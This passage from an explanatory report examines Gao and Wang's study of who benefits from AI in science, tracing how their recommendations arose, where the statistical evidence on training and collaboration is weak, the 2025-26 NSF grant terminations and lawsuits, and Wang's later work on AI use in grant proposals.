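The forecast could fail even if both earlier steps hold. Hit papers always make up 5% of a field's papers, so AI can't raise everyone's hit rate. This makes the warning more serious in one way, because extra hits for men who adopt AI must mean fewer hits for others. But it also means that the advantage of using AI fades as AI spreads. Once every paper in a field uses AI, AI papers have a hit rate of exactly 5%. Any part of the gap that exists because women use AI less would then close, but any part that exists because readers give women less credit for the same work would remain.

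It also isn't clear that disciplines with many women are falling further behind. Gao and Wang estimate that AI advances since 2015 raised the 2019 direct AI use score by 30% in sociology and 27% in political science, but by only 24% in physics and engineering. The absolute gap could still grow, since a 24% increase in a high score is larger than a 30% increase in a score half as high.

### What the authors said in public

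Gao and Wang emphasized different findings in discussing the study. In Northwestern University's press release, Gao said that women and minorities "are benefiting the least" and asked how to reduce the disparities. Gao was more careful with Kellogg Insight, saying that if AI continues to benefit research, people should be concerned about who gets the benefits. Wang told the same outlet that "the crucial insight of the paper" was the mismatch between the supply of AI talent and the demand for it across disciplines. Wang's question about which levers in science policy might help concerned this mismatch, not women or minorities.

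According to the press release, AI's benefits "do not extend equitably to women and minority researchers", whereas Gao and Wang write in their discussion section that underrepresented groups "may benefit less". The paper's results section also omits this hedge, so the press office isn't solely to blame. Both texts keep "may" for the forecast. The release also leaves out that the main evidence compares disciplines.

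### Where the recommendations came from

Gao and Wang make five recommendations in the published paper, some of them only as suggestions:

- Expand the "AI-related professoriate" (university faculty who work on AI) by broadening participation and opportunities in AI research.
- Increase funding and educational programs for women and underrepresented groups in AI-related fields.
- Teach more AI across disciplines, so that each can develop its own experts.
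- Encourage collaboration between specialists in a subject and AI researchers.
- Keep the estimates of AI's benefits up to date, because AI changes quickly.

Only the first two recommendations directly address the warning about inequality, and neither was in the original preprint. In that April 2023 version, Gao and Wang gave the warning but wrote only that it had "implications" for building a diverse workforce. Both recommendations appear in the June 2024 version, where Gao and Wang cite only one source for them, the National Network for Critical Technology Assessment's 2023 report *Securing America's Future*.

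The network was a group of scholars who studied how the US government could assess important technologies. The National Science Foundation (NSF), a major government funder of research, funded it as a pilot, according to *Securing Our Future* (2023), the think tank ITIF's announcement of the report's launch that October. NSF also helped to fund Gao and Wang's study.

In the report's AI chapter, the network recommends more funding for women and underrepresented groups to pursue graduate study in AI-related fields, similar to Gao and Wang's proposal. It also recommends redesigning university curricula and making it easier for departments to collaborate with AI experts.

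The network wanted to expand the "AI-related professoriate" by allowing more foreign graduates of US PhD programs to stay in the country. That would give universities more people to teach AI, but it wouldn't necessarily raise the share of women or minority scientists among them. Gao and Wang kept the phrase but replaced the immigration proposal with a call for broader participation.

Citing the report adds little independent support, because the evidence in its AI chapter on who benefits from AI in science comes from Wang and Gao's project. Wang was also one of the chapter's five lead researchers, and Gao contributed to it.

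In the global competitiveness chapter of the National Network for Critical Technology Assessment's *Securing America's Future*, other researchers conclude that NSF underfunds women in computing, particularly women of color. They recommend targeted funding to counteract bias among reviewers and in citations. This argument would hold even if AI had no effect on inequality. But they compared only authors who had funding, so they can't show how many capable people never got any.

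### Would AI training narrow the gap?

Gao and Wang base their case for more AI teaching on 4.2 million English-language university syllabi from 2000 to 2018. They measured AI teaching in each discipline by the share of its syllabus references that are AI publications, using only syllabi from 2014 onwards with at least five references. Across 17 disciplines, AI teaching rises with the direct AI use score, but the correlation falls from 0.694 to 0.493 (P = 0.074) when computer science, mathematics and engineering are excluded. The same exclusion lowers the correlation with the potential AI benefit score from 0.609 to 0.263 (P = 0.363). Gao and Wang take this as a sign that most disciplines train too few people in AI.

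A weaker correlation doesn't show that. The correlation of 0.493 among the remaining 14 disciplines has a 95% interval from -0.051 to 0.811, so the true correlation could be as strong as the one for all 17. Removing the disciplines with the highest scores also tends to weaken a correlation, because the remaining ones differ less. More fundamentally, a correlation doesn't measure whether there is enough teaching. If every discipline taught a tenth of the AI its students needed, the correlation between teaching and need would be perfect.

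The evidence for a mismatch also weakened between versions. In the April 2023 preprint, the correlation between AI teaching and direct AI use was only 0.325 (P = 0.256) when the three disciplines were excluded. Most disciplines may well teach too little AI, but showing this would require a measure of how much AI teaching their students need.

The evidence on collaboration comes from AI papers with at least two authors in disciplines other than computer science. Teams of only specialists in other disciplines wrote 42.1% of these papers, mixed teams of specialists and computer scientists wrote 32.6%, and teams of only computer scientists wrote 21.6%. Mixed teams write a larger share in disciplines that use more AI (r = 0.841), and in engineering their share grew from 21% in 1990 to 44% in 2019.

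Neither result shows that training or collaboration would narrow a demographic gap. The syllabi don't show who took the courses, and Gao and Wang sorted co-authors by discipline, not by gender or race. The university adds in its press release that equitable AI training may help close the gap, but Gao and Wang say in the paper only that more training would help disciplines.

Whether training narrows a gap depends partly on who gets it. Suppose 60% of the men and 40% of the women in a department can use machine learning. A compulsory course that brings both groups to 90% closes the gap. But if half of the untrained men and a quarter of the untrained women take an optional course, the figures rise to 80% and 55%, and the gap grows from 20 points to 25. Encouraging everyone to collaborate with computer scientists might also help men and white researchers most, because Gao and Wang found a stronger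 link between such collaboration and leading a field for those groups.

The strongest argument for training is that disciplines with many women use less AI and probably teach less of it. Teaching AI in every discipline would reach many women who now get little training. If women gain less because they use AI less, or because men find expert collaborators more easily, learning the skills themselves would help them. The larger gains from generative AI among early-career researchers suggest that a new tool can help people who start out behind. But AI training won't fix the problem if women gain less because their papers get less credit.

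Gao and Wang cite no trial of AI training or targeted funding to support these recommendations. In the chapter on competitiveness, the network's researchers say more work is needed to learn which policies would best increase the participation of women and minority scientists in grants. They suggest experiments, including some that would use NSF grants. Such experiments are sensible and should come before any confident claim that a particular program will narrow the gap.

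### Federal programs since 2025

NSF has since turned against programs like those Gao and Wang recommend. AERA's *National Science Foundation Issues Statement on Priorities, Cancels Chunk of Ongoing Grants* (2025) describes the new priorities the agency announced on April 18, 2025. According to the text that NJIT, a New Jersey university, sent to its researchers, efforts to broaden participation "should not preference some groups at the expense of others" and must create opportunities for all Americans.

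NSF applied a similar rule to programs required by law. NASA Watch's *Rethinking the Science Priorities at NSF* quotes the rule, which bars these projects from favoring or excluding anyone, even indirectly, because of race, sex or another legally protected characteristic. The government therefore gave two reasons for the cuts: programs should treat individuals equally, and agencies can end grants that no longer fit their priorities.

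NSF terminated about 1,600 grants worth more than $1 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *National Science Foundation Fails to Escape Suit From Academics* (2026). Chicago State University's *NSF’s grant cuts fall heaviest on scientists from underrepresented groups* reports that more than half of the first 1,500 or so aimed to bring underrepresented groups into science, and that Black scientists, women and people with disabilities often led them. These counts cover all of science and don't show how many of the grants involved AI.

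The main legal objection is that Congress told NSF to run such programs. Democracy Forward (2025), a legal organization, makes this argument in a complaint on behalf of the American Association of Physics Teachers and other groups. UC Davis notes that since a 2010 law, NSF's goals have included expanding the participation of women and underrepresented groups. Critics also complain about how NSF ended the grants. Higher Ed Dive describes termination notices with repeated typos and boilerplate, which suggest that nobody reviewed the grants individually.

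In September 2025, Judge Jia Cobb declined to halt the terminations while the physics teachers' case continued. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Association of Physics Teachers v. National Science Foundation*, she concluded that claims about past terminations probably belong in the Court of Federal Claims and that the groups had not shown that their constitutional claims were likely to succeed. But on March 25, 2026, she allowed claims under the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how agencies make decisions, to go ahead. That ruling lets the groups argue those claims but does not decide whether the terminations were illegal.

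In a separate case, Judge Cronan also declined to block NSF's policy, finding that its text doesn't require the agency to stop supporting such projects. NTD's *Judge Declines to Block National Science Foundation From Ending DEI-Related Grants* gives the example of the University of Northern Colorado, which had nine NSF-funded programs to promote minority participation and lost funding for only one.

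Researchers at the University of California had more success. In June 2025, Judge Lin ordered agencies to reinstate grants in their case, according to the law firm Steptoe's *In Suit Brought by UCLA Faculty, Court Orders Trump Administration*. Science reports that the judge faulted the agencies for not providing "any reasoned explanation" for the terminations.

In August 2025 the Supreme Court sided with the government and allowed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, to terminate diversity-related grants for now, according to The Washington Times (2025). The challengers' lawyers said the order still prevented NIH from using the same directives to end future grants. All of these rulings are preliminary, and the physics teachers' case was still open after the March 2026 decision.

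NSF's stated priorities would rule out a fellowship only for women in machine learning, but they should allow a course that teaches AI to every psychology or sociology student, even though many of those students would be women. NSF might still object if the organizers had chosen those disciplines because they include many women, since its rule also covers indirect preference.

### Wang's work on AI in 2026

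Wang's more recent research on AI focuses on a different risk, that AI may make science less original. In *The Rise of Large Language Models* (2026), Qian, Wen and colleagues, including Wang as corresponding author, looked for signs of AI-written text in NSF and NIH grant proposals. They had a language model rewrite abstracts from 2021, before ChatGPT, and used the differences in word frequencies to estimate AI use in later abstracts. Their data included about 5,700 confidential proposals from two universities, some unsuccessful, and about 131,000 awarded grants.

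Qian and colleagues compared proposals by the same investigator. Those with more AI use tended to have abstracts closer to what the agency had funded the year before. Among awarded grants, moving from low to high AI use (the 25th to the 75th percentile) was associated with a drop in distinctiveness of about 5 percentile points at NSF and 4 at NIH. At NIH, a similar difference in AI use was associated with a 4-percentage-point higher chance of funding and, among awarded grants, about 5% more publications. Neither relationship was significant at NSF.

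Qian and colleagues stress that these are correlations. Investigators may use AI more for proposals that were already safe. But the additional NIH publications were mostly not hit papers, which is relevant to the 2024 warning. If this pattern lasts, AI help with writing may bring scientists more papers without the rise in hit rates that Gao and Wang found after scientists took up AI research. The follow-up covers only one to two years, so it is too early to tell.

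The study's main text doesn't analyze results by gender or race. Comparing investigators with themselves keeps fixed differences between men and women from distorting the average result, but the average can't show whether women gain less. Qian and colleagues could check this by analyzing each group separately, although they might again have to guess gender and race from names.

This would be worth doing because the network's researchers report that minority scientists and white women tend to study different topics from white men. If AI makes proposals more like recently funded work, it could discourage research on those topics. But it could also help these scientists present their ideas in a form that reviewers are used to.

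In the *Nature* essay *AI agents are ‘aeroplanes for the mind’*, Wang (2026) argues that the goal should be to preserve "creativity, responsibility and surprise" rather than to automate science completely. AI agents are programs that can carry out many steps of a task on their own. Wang writes that they can speed up work more than earlier computers did, but are harder to control and can cause much more damage when they go wrong. The summary in Kellogg Insight's *Aeroplanes for the mind* (2026) covers Wang's advice that researchers stay in command of their agents and his view that agents should "think" differently from one another. The summary doesn't mention women or minority scientists.

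*Northwestern’s Dashun Wang Receives 2026 Lagrange Prize*, a November 2026 profile from the Northwestern Innovation Institute, also does not mention demographic gaps, though it covers both the grant study and the essay. In it, Wang calls on funders to "leave room for ideas that look unfamiliar or risky".
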